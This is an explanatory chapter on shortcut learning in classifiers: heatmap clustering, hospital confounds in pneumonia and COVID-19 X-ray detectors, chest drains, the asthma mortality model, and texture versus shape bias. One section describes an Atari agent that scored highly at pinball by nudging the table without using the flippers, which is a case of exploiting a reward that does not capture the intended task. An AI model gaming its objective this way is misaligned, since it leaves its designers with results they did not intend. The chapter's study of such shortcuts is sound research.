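Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person may miss a strategy that the classifier uses on only a few pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts the heatmaps into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in a class and shrink it to a grid of 20 by 20.
2. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
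3. Look for groups with many links inside them and few links between them.
4. Show the groups to a person, who judges whether each strategy is legitimate.

The third step uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix calculated from the links. If the heatmaps fall into four completely separate groups, exactly four of its eigenvalues are zero. Real groups are usually connected by a few links, so the researchers look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

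The method found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies to label pictures "horse". One group of heatmaps centred on a horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other features of show jumping. The other two centred on the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. Because the classifier also used riders and hurdles, it could score well even though four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Grouping the photographs instead of the heatmaps did not separate the tagged ones, because a tag covers so few pixels.

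The method also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had passed the test with the horse tag. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded non-square pictures by repeating their border pixels. Around aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network used it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this.

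The analysis looks for groups that differ from each other, so it might miss a shortcut that a classifier uses in the same way on every picture of a class. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes the analysis as early work and notes that it still needs a person at the end. Using later methods, Pahde and colleagues found and reduced reliance on artefacts in four medical datasets, including in vision transformers, a newer kind of network (*Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, 2025).

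### A pinball agent that did without flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the same technique to networks that play Atari video games. One network scored above human level at Video Pinball, but its heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers. It played entirely by nudging the table. It steered the ball through one switch four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to another switch and scored there indefinitely. It never nudged hard enough to trigger the tilt penalty, although a few such nudges would end the game on a real machine.

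The pinball agent differs from the horse classifier, which relied on a source tag, because the agent did not respond to a correlate in place of what it was meant to respond to. Its designers rewarded it for scoring points, which it did. If there was a fault, it was that the score did not fully capture what people mean by playing pinball. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that the agent stayed within the rules and did what its training rewarded.

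In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the researchers found a failure in an agent with a high score. Late in a game, the agent sometimes lost the ball while the paddle was against the right-hand edge. It then chose to move right, which changed nothing on the screen, so it kept making the same choice and never launched a new ball. They attribute this to a lack of training on nearly cleared screens. The fault had little effect in ordinary play because the agent made a random move 10% of the time, and eventually one of these restarted the game.

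### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Developers now often train a small classifier on top of a foundation model, which has learned a general way of representing images from a very large collection. A shortcut in the foundation model can then affect every classifier that uses it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in several models that had learned without labels for the task. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study, but the figures here are from the preprint.

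Their medical example imitates the early COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of infected patients existed. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 from a public GitHub collection, of which 342 were positive. They then trained a classifier on representations from PubMedCLIP, a foundation model adapted to medical images and their captions.

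The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy on the test set, with positive and negative cases weighted equally. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was only 75.2%. It wrongly reported COVID-19 in about ten of the 25 negative GitHub scans (40%). That is a small sample, but all the positive scans came from GitHub, so a classifier that relied on signs of a scan's origin would make this kind of mistake.

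To find out what PubMedCLIP used, Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP, an existing method that extends relevance propagation to pairs of images. It divides the similarity between two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. In example pairs of COVID-19 scans, the similarity came from text-like annotations that appeared in both. The researchers think this explains the false alarms. Their explanation is plausible, but heatmaps of example pairs are weaker evidence than a test with edited pictures.

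The researchers did run such a test on trucks. In CLIP, a foundation model, the similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks depended partly on a logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers put a logo on every picture, the accuracy of a classifier using CLIP to distinguish eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Classifiers using two other foundation models, whose heatmaps had highlighted the truck itself, lost at most 0.3 percentage points. After the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, the CLIP classifier's accuracy on pictures with the logo was 85.0%.

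### Which region, and what about it

A heatmap shows which parts of a picture contributed to an answer, but not which property of those parts mattered. If it highlights a horse's flank, the classifier may have used the outline, the colour or the texture of the coat. Nor does highlighting on the source tag show whether the classifier needed those particular letters or would have responded to any small text in that corner. A tester could check this by putting different text in the same place and the same text elsewhere.

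Kauffmann and colleagues describe a factory-inspection program for which this gap mattered in practice. The program flags a product as defective if its photograph differs too much, pixel by pixel, from photographs of flawless products. Most of the relevance in its heatmaps fell on the actual defects, and some was scattered over the background. When the researchers also broke the relevance down by fineness of detail, they found that the scattered part came mostly from very fine detail. When they then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail away, the share of defective products that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%.

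Heatmaps can still correct a mistaken inference from test scores. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their neural network's success at detecting horses varied with whether the picture contained a hurdle. This suggests that the network relied on hurdles, but its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in mid-jump. Pictures with hurdles also tend to show the horse from the front and in the air, so comparing scores on real photographs with and without hurdles could not separate the effect of the hurdle from that of the pose.

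### When the user does not know what to look for

Anyone who sees a heatmap centred on a copyright notice will realise that something is wrong. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations also help a user who has no particular spurious correlate in mind and may never see a picture that contains it. The researchers planted the correlates themselves. In one task, judging a child's age group from a hand X-ray, they added a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty. In other versions they used a striped pattern or a blurred background.

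They first used conflict cases to confirm which models relied on the planted signal. They took images without the signal that a model had not assigned to the class associated with it, added the signal, and measured how often the model switched to that class. They classified a model as relying on the signal if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

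Adebayo and colleagues tested four ways of producing heatmaps, though not relevance propagation. On hand X-rays with the tag, all four highlighted it for models that relied on it, but they also partly highlighted it for normal models. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score where 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate. The heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for models that relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal models. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore a reason to run a conflict case, but it cannot replace one. None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur, even to someone who knew about it.

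On images without the tag, the heatmap has no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such heatmaps would not alert a user to the problem. Their measurements support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, because for three of the four methods, heatmaps from models that relied on the tag only weakly resembled those from normal models, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But a user normally has only one model and no normal version to compare it with. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch. A heatmap of a misclassified picture without the patch showed no sign of the cause, which the researchers found only by tracing the prediction back to the training images.

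Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. With no explanations, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted signal was 4. Explanations without a warning about possible signals lowered the median to 3, so people became more doubtful but did not reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, the median was as low as 2 only in the group that used concept activation, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user chooses in advance.

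Some later results are more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to evaluate explanation methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown correlates after all. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes an automated search for sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations. The researchers planted five correlates, and the classifiers learned to rely on four. The search clearly identified three of the four and raised no false alarms. For the fourth, wind, it reported only a continuous sound. The researchers knew every correlate in these controlled datasets, so the result does not establish how many shortcuts the search would miss in ordinary recordings.

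*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, combines the search with a test. For each candidate cue, it takes the training examples that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one usually associated with it. If the classifier still gives the associated label significantly more often than it does when the cue is absent, the researchers test the cue in a second stage on counterfactual versions of the text.

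## Testing at another hospital: pneumonia and other chest X-ray detectors

Editing a correlate out of an image works only if the tester knows what the correlate is and can change it without changing anything else. This is often impossible with chest X-rays, because traces of the machine and the hospital can be spread across the whole image. A tester can instead test the same detector on scans from another hospital, where different features accompany the disease. Medical researchers call this external validation. Internal validation uses new scans from the hospitals that supplied the training data, so it preserves their correlations. If a detector relies on a feature that accompanied pneumonia only at the first hospital, the second hospital's ordinary patients will include many conflict cases, in which the feature or the disease is present without the other.

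Researchers usually report the result as an area under the curve, or AUC. A detector gives every scan a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score from one hospital leaves that hospital's AUC unchanged, but it can raise the AUC considerably when scans from two hospitals are mixed.

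### Three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. According to the radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

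The patients account for part of this difference. Most Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana scans were of outpatients. The labels account for another part, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai scans counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. The labels are also an indirect measure of the disease, since, as Zech and colleagues acknowledge, a doctor needs the patient's symptoms as well as the X-ray to diagnose pneumonia.

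They trained one network on NIH scans, one on Mount Sinai scans and one on both, and tested each on scans from patients it had not seen. These are the AUCs:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIH** | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| **Mount Sinai** | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| **Both** | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two networks did significantly worse at each other's hospital than at their own. Their smaller declines in Indiana were not statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

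The third network did at least as well in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, as at the two sites where it had trained. When tested on each separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its AUC of 0.931 on the mixed scans overstated its skill at either site, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is not evidence of a large loss of skill in Indiana.

When scans from the two hospitals are mixed, even a rule that ignores the image can produce such a number. Zech and colleagues ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan and got an AUC of 0.861. A rough calculation from the numbers of scans explains this. If we pair a random scan with pneumonia and a random scan without it, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 73% of the time, and the rule orders them correctly. In about 2% of pairs the hospitals are reversed, and the rule orders them incorrectly.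 In the remaining quarter, both scans come from the same hospital and the rule does no better than chance. Getting half of those right brings the total to about 0.86.

By the same arithmetic, the third network must have ordered about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly, the same share as the rule. On pairs from the same hospital, it did about as well as a network trained only at that hospital.

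This is consistent with the network using the hospital as a clue, but does not prove it. The network trained only at Mount Sinai also did better on the mixed scans (0.862) than at either hospital separately, even though it could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer at the NIH. Perhaps scans of very sick inpatients look more like pneumonia.

### Changing where the disease is common

To test the idea directly, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a separate network on each set.

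| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on scans from those two hospitals. This happened even when the researchers made the NIH the hospital with more pneumonia, so Mount Sinai's patients looking sicker cannot explain it. The networks did not improve on scans from Indiana. Those trained on unbalanced sets may have done worse there than the one trained on the balanced set, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.552 to 0.730 for the last row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set).

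This is the paper's best evidence that the pneumonia networks used a scan's hospital of origin. But the five networks are different mechanisms, so comparing them shows what each set of training data encouraged, not how any one network would respond if a scan appeared to come from a different hospital. The comparison also leaves open whether a detector should use a hospital's rate of disease at all, since doctors also consider how common a disease is.

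### The metal token

Radiology technicians place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to show which side of the body is which, and different hospitals use different tokens. Zech and colleagues found that a network they had trained to identify the hospital responded to these tokens. Many people mistakenly think this network was trained to detect pneumonia.

That network identified 99.95% of the NIH scans, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans and 95.6% of the Indiana scans. Its heatmaps often highlighted the token. But when the researchers divided 100 NIH scans into 49 regions each, the network could identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average. It therefore did not need the token to identify the hospital.

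Even within Mount Sinai, another network separated inpatient scans from emergency department scans without error in 6,254 cases. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency scans with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among emergency patients (32.8%).

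In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) combine these findings into one account. In it, a pneumonia classifier learned to identify the hospital, for example by its metal token, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to predict reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". This account has some basis in the original work. The preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), already claims in its summary that networks detected where an X-ray came from and adjusted their predictions accordingly.

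The measurements support a weaker claim, because nobody in the study removed or swapped a token to see whether this changed a pneumonia network's output. The third network also reached AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within single hospitals, where identifying the hospital cannot help because it is the same for every scan in the test. Identifying the department could not have helped much either, because ranking inpatients above emergency patients would give an AUC of only about 0.51. The network probably learned something about the disease, although other correlates within each hospital, such as the use of a portable scanner, may have contributed.

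A detector may not use the hospital to detect disease even if its internal features reveal where a scan came from. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify a scan's origin from a network's internal features. It was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then trained the network to hide this information, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 85.0% but did not reliably improve disease detection on another set of scans. Those scans came originally from the NIH, one of the two training sources, so the experiment provides little evidence about performance at a new hospital.

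### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the collection

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained detectors on positive scans from one source and negative scans from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee investigated such detectors in a 2021 study, which is also a chapter of DeGrave (2024), *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. Janizek described the problem to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) as "worst-case confounding", which lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of the disease. In the four-cell table, both conflict cells are almost empty.

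DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this situation by combining 112,120 NIH scans, none showing COVID-19, with 408 scans from the public GitHub collection, about three-quarters of them positive. Kauffmann and colleagues later used the same two sources. DeGrave's second dataset seemed safer because its 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive scans came from hospitals in a single region.

The network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new scans from that dataset and 0.76 on scans from the second. The network trained on the second dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on scans from that dataset and 0.70 on scans from the first. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first network lost nearly half of its advantage over chance and the second lost about 60%. Nine other network designs, including some that other groups had built for COVID-19, showed similar losses.

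A detector can do worse at a new hospital even if it hasn't learned a shortcut, because the disease may look different there or the people who labelled the scans may have defined "positive" differently. Many GitHub scans came from scientific publications, which tend to show obvious disease, while the positive labels in the second dataset came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a scan as positive only if a radiologist had also seen signs of COVID-19, and found that the performance gap remained.

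They then looked for the features responsible. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the side markers, the edges of the image and arrows drawn on the scans for publication. They also trained an image-generating network to make positive scans look negative and the reverse. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, as well as the markers and the brightness of the borders.

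Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative scan directly tested their influence on the detector, which the pneumonia study had not done. On the negative scan, the detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. On the positive scan, it fell only to about 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects, and the marker effect also appeared in a random sample of scans. The markers therefore strongly influenced the detector's estimate but did not determine it alone.

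The researchers retrained the detector on only the central part of each scan, cutting off most of the text markers, but it did no better on scans from elsewhere. They suspect it used other clues to the source, such as shoulder position or the size of the lungs in the picture. Using a collection in which the positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals over the same period did help. The AUC on the first dataset rose from 0.70 to 0.80, although the new collection was only about a twentieth the size of the old one. The heatmaps still showed some weight on areas outside the lungs.

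### Correlates that every hospital shares

Testing a detector at another hospital exposes its reliance on a correlate only if that correlate's relation to the disease is different there. In both COVID-19 datasets, men were more likely than women to be positive. A detector that gave men higher scores would gain from this on both, and the external test would not distinguish this gain from skill at detecting the disease.

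DeGrave and colleagues showed that the same kind of network can determine a patient's sex from an X-ray very accurately, even on scans from the other dataset. They think their detectors probably used the patient's sex, and conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Their evidence that the detectors used sex is weaker than their evidence about the markers, because showing that a network can learn a patient's sex does not show that the COVID-19 detectors relied on it.

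A clearer example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, and it appears with collapsed lungs wherever doctors use this treatment.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that Zech had trained on the NIH scans. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then checked all the collapsed lungs in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

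These failures affect the patients who most need the detector. A drain means a doctor has already found the collapsed lung and begun to treat it, after which it is usually harmless, whereas an untreated one can kill. The drain is a correlate that appears only after somebody has recognised the reason-giving fact, the collapsed lung, and acted on it. It is therefore missing whenever the detector could alert doctors to a collapse they haven't found. In an emergency department, a detector that relies on drains would miss the patient who has just arrived.

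It is less certain how far this network relied on the drain itself. If both AUCs had used the same scans without collapsed lungs for comparison, the overall AUC would be about 0.91, but it is 0.87, and the paper does not explain the difference. Grouping the collapsed lungs automatically avoids this problem and also suggests that the network relied on the drain. In the group where the network made few errors, 84% had a drain, compared with 17% in the group where it made many. But the cases without drains may also have been harder to see or less accurately labelled, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues recognise. Testing the network on scans with the drain erased, or on scans with a drain and no collapsed lung, would show whether it relied on the drain itself.

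The poor result matters to patients whatever its cause. A hip fracture detector from the same paper had a similar weakness that its good average didn't show. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

Testing at another hospital would probably not have revealed the problem with drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) still describes the drain as a typical shortcut, and cites later work that found the same pattern in the NIH scans and in CheXpert, another large public collection. Zech and colleagues had warned that a detector relying on common medical practice might generalise well but be of little use.

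### Tests that stay in one hospital

Correlates that every hospital shares need a different test, which recent image-editing software makes possible. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds the signs of a chosen disease to an existing chest X-ray. The researchers added signs of one disease to disease-free scans and checked whether existing detectors changed their scores for other diseases. Adding fluid in the lungs, for instance, should not raise a detector's score for hernia.

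Every detector tested failed to some extent. Each added disease changed the scores for all the others. The least affected detector, a foundation model called Ark+, still gave higher scores for every other finding when the scan contained a lung mass. A network trained only on NIH scans was less affected than many others, so newer and broader models were not always better in this respect.

These are conflict cases, since the added disease is present and the one being scored is supposed to be absent. The method can therefore find a correlate even if that correlate accompanies the disease at every hospital. But the edit must add only the intended disease. If the program adds faint signs of pneumonia along with fluid, a detector that raises its pneumonia score is responding correctly.

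A cruder test removes the reason-giving fact completely. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, covered the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and found that networks trained on the PadChest collection still did better than chance with every masking method tried. The rest of the image evidently contains clues to the diagnosis. But masked images can't show how much a detector relies on those clues when the lungs are also visible.

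### When asthma predicts survival

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a single weight. But another program, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

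In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients overall. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

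Asthma was a good reason to predict survival, given how hospitals treated patients who had it, and also a good reason to admit them. An admission policy based on the prediction would send patients with asthma home because earlier patients with asthma had done well in hospital.

Some invented numbers make the gap clear. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, 25% would die if sent home, and 11% of all other patients die under their usual treatment. A model trained on the records will learn the 5% and rank the patients with asthma as the safest. It estimates

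*P*(death | asthma, the usual treatment for asthma patients),

but the person deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know

*P*(death | asthma, no admission).

The records contain hardly any cases from which to estimate the second number, and as Caruana notes, collecting them by withholding care would be unethical.

This case differs from the others because the model correctly answered the question it was trained to answer. A test at a second hospital would confirm the rule if doctors there also sent patients with asthma to intensive care. The correlation would disappear only when people acted on the prediction and stopped the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

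The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without patients with asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them change the weight by hand.

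Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a model that is both more accurate and open to inspection. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus a few from pairs of features:

score = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ⱼ is a feature such as age or asthma, and a doctor can look at each *f* as a graph. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It also associated asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death. The researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive treatment explains the last two patterns as well, but would want to investigate before changing anything.

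An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The repaired model should then do slightly worse on the old records, because patients with asthma did survive more often in them. Anyone choosing between the two versions by their AUC on those records would therefore pick the original model, which sends patients with asthma home.

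## Setting two cues against each other: texture and shape in image models

Since 2018 researchers have disagreed about whether image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape, and about whether the standard test can settle the question. Texture is harder to separate from what the classifier was supposed to find than a copyright notice, a metal token or a chest drain is. An elephant's wrinkled skin, for example, is part of the elephant. The texture is still only correlated with being an elephant, since a rubber mat could have the same surface, but the same is true of the elephant's outline, and people routinely rely on outlines.

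### A cat with an elephant's skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known statement of the claim. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image. Many researchers assumed that its layers combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by showing people and four networks black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than the people, but the networks had been trained on ImageNet's photographs, so they might have failed only because the pictures looked so unfamiliar. A better test needed pictures that looked more like photographs but whose shape and texture matched different objects.

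The researchers made these pictures by style transfer:

1. Choose a photograph of an object, such as a cat on a white background, and a picture of a texture, such as elephant skin. For objects like bottles, the texture is a crowd of bottles side by side.
2. Feed both to a trained network and record how strongly each of its features responds at each position.
3. Adjust the pixels of a new picture until its features respond in roughly the same places as for the cat, while its overall statistics match those of the elephant skin.

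The statistics in the third step form a table called a Gram matrix:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*) *F*ⱼ(*p*)

Here *F*ᵢ(*p*) is the response of feature *i* at position *p*. Because the sum covers every position, the matrix records which features occur together but not where.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories. They excluded from the analysis the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers did not mention shape or texture in the instructions, and told participants there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the pictures using ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which the researchers grouped into the same 16 categories.

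The score is the share of shape answers among those that matched either cue:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for an image of a cat with an elephant's skin. The next most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan, not any kind of cat.

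In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape and report the texture, but participants' shape share was still about 70%. In another, the researchers filled silhouettes with textures instead of using style transfer. People still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the strength of that preference depends partly on how the images are made.

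### Training on paintings

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks used texture because it was useful for classifying ImageNet images. To test this, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left the shapes mostly intact but made the textures useless as clues. Training ResNet-50 on these pictures raised its shape share from 22% to 81%.

A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels helped confirm that the repainting had worked. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When the researchers trained and tested the same design on repainted photographs, the figure fell to 10.0%. Small patches are evidently enough for much of ImageNet, so a network can do well on it without learning whole shapes.

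The retrained ResNet-50 also handled most kinds of distortion better, and its top five predictions included the correct label for 82.6% of ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues see this as a sign that features learned from the repainted pictures generalise well. However, they started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, which makes the result less surprising.

The link between shape and robustness is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. The network trained only on repainted pictures had a high shape share, but on a standard set of 15 corruptions, including noise, fog and blur, its error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the original network's 76.7. A network trained on both repainted and original pictures did better, scoring 69.3.

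### Cropping, blur and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the random cropping developers usually apply to training images contributes to texture bias. A random crop may contain as little as 8% of a photograph. A crop of a cat's flank shows the coat but not the outline, so texture becomes the more dependable clue. When Hermann and colleagues cropped around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape share rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

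They then added distortions that resemble what people encounter in everyday vision, such as changes of colour, blur and noise. Each row of the table adds to the one above:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape share | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| With colour changes, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| With crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
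| With more frequent distortions and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The network's design mattered much less. Replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism used in transformers, left the shape share at about 20%. CNNs could also learn to classify conflicting pictures by shape when the researchers trained them to. On large letters made of small copies of another letter, they learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The texture preference therefore seems to come mainly from the training pictures and how developers prepare them.

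### Larger models and models that take instructions

Later models have higher shape shares. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match to human shape preference at the time. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model and answer questions about pictures. When these models chose from a list of labels, their shape shares ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP, which supplies the image network for many of them, scored about 60% on its own.

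The wording of the question also affected the result. Gavrikov and colleagues searched for effective prompts and moved one model's shape share between 49% and 72%, with little change in how often it named one of the two cues. They searched on the same pictures they used for the test, so this shows only that such prompts exist. But the model's weights stayed the same, so the weights alone do not determine its shape share.

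Training with language seems to help smaller networks too. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in networks trained with guidance from text. However, a network that favours shape over texture may still not process the shape as a whole. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measured this ability in 86 networks and found that the usual shape-versus-texture score did not fully explain it.

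### Preference and reliance

The most direct challenge to the original claim is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025). It argues that the style-transfer pictures favour texture, because the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, and that the texture often brings colour and bits of outline with it. The human results may favour shape, since people answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

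Their main objection is that a forced choice between two cues measures preference, when the relevant quantity is reliance, meaning how much worse the network does without a cue. For example, suppose a network gives each label 3 points if the texture matches and 2 if the shape matches, then picks the label with the most points. For a cat with an elephant's skin, "elephant" beats "cat" by 3 to 2. Texture wins in every such picture, so the shape share is 0%. But if someone smooths away the texture of an ordinary cat, "cat" still wins by 2 to 0, so the network loses no accuracy without texture even though it always prefers texture when the cues conflict.

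If the points were swapped, the network would choose shape in every conflict, but it would still need texture for any photograph in which a sofa hides most of the cat.

Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the results, and this time the people chose from written labels. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy each retained.

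| | Shape shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shape shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel, and are not inherently biased towards texture.

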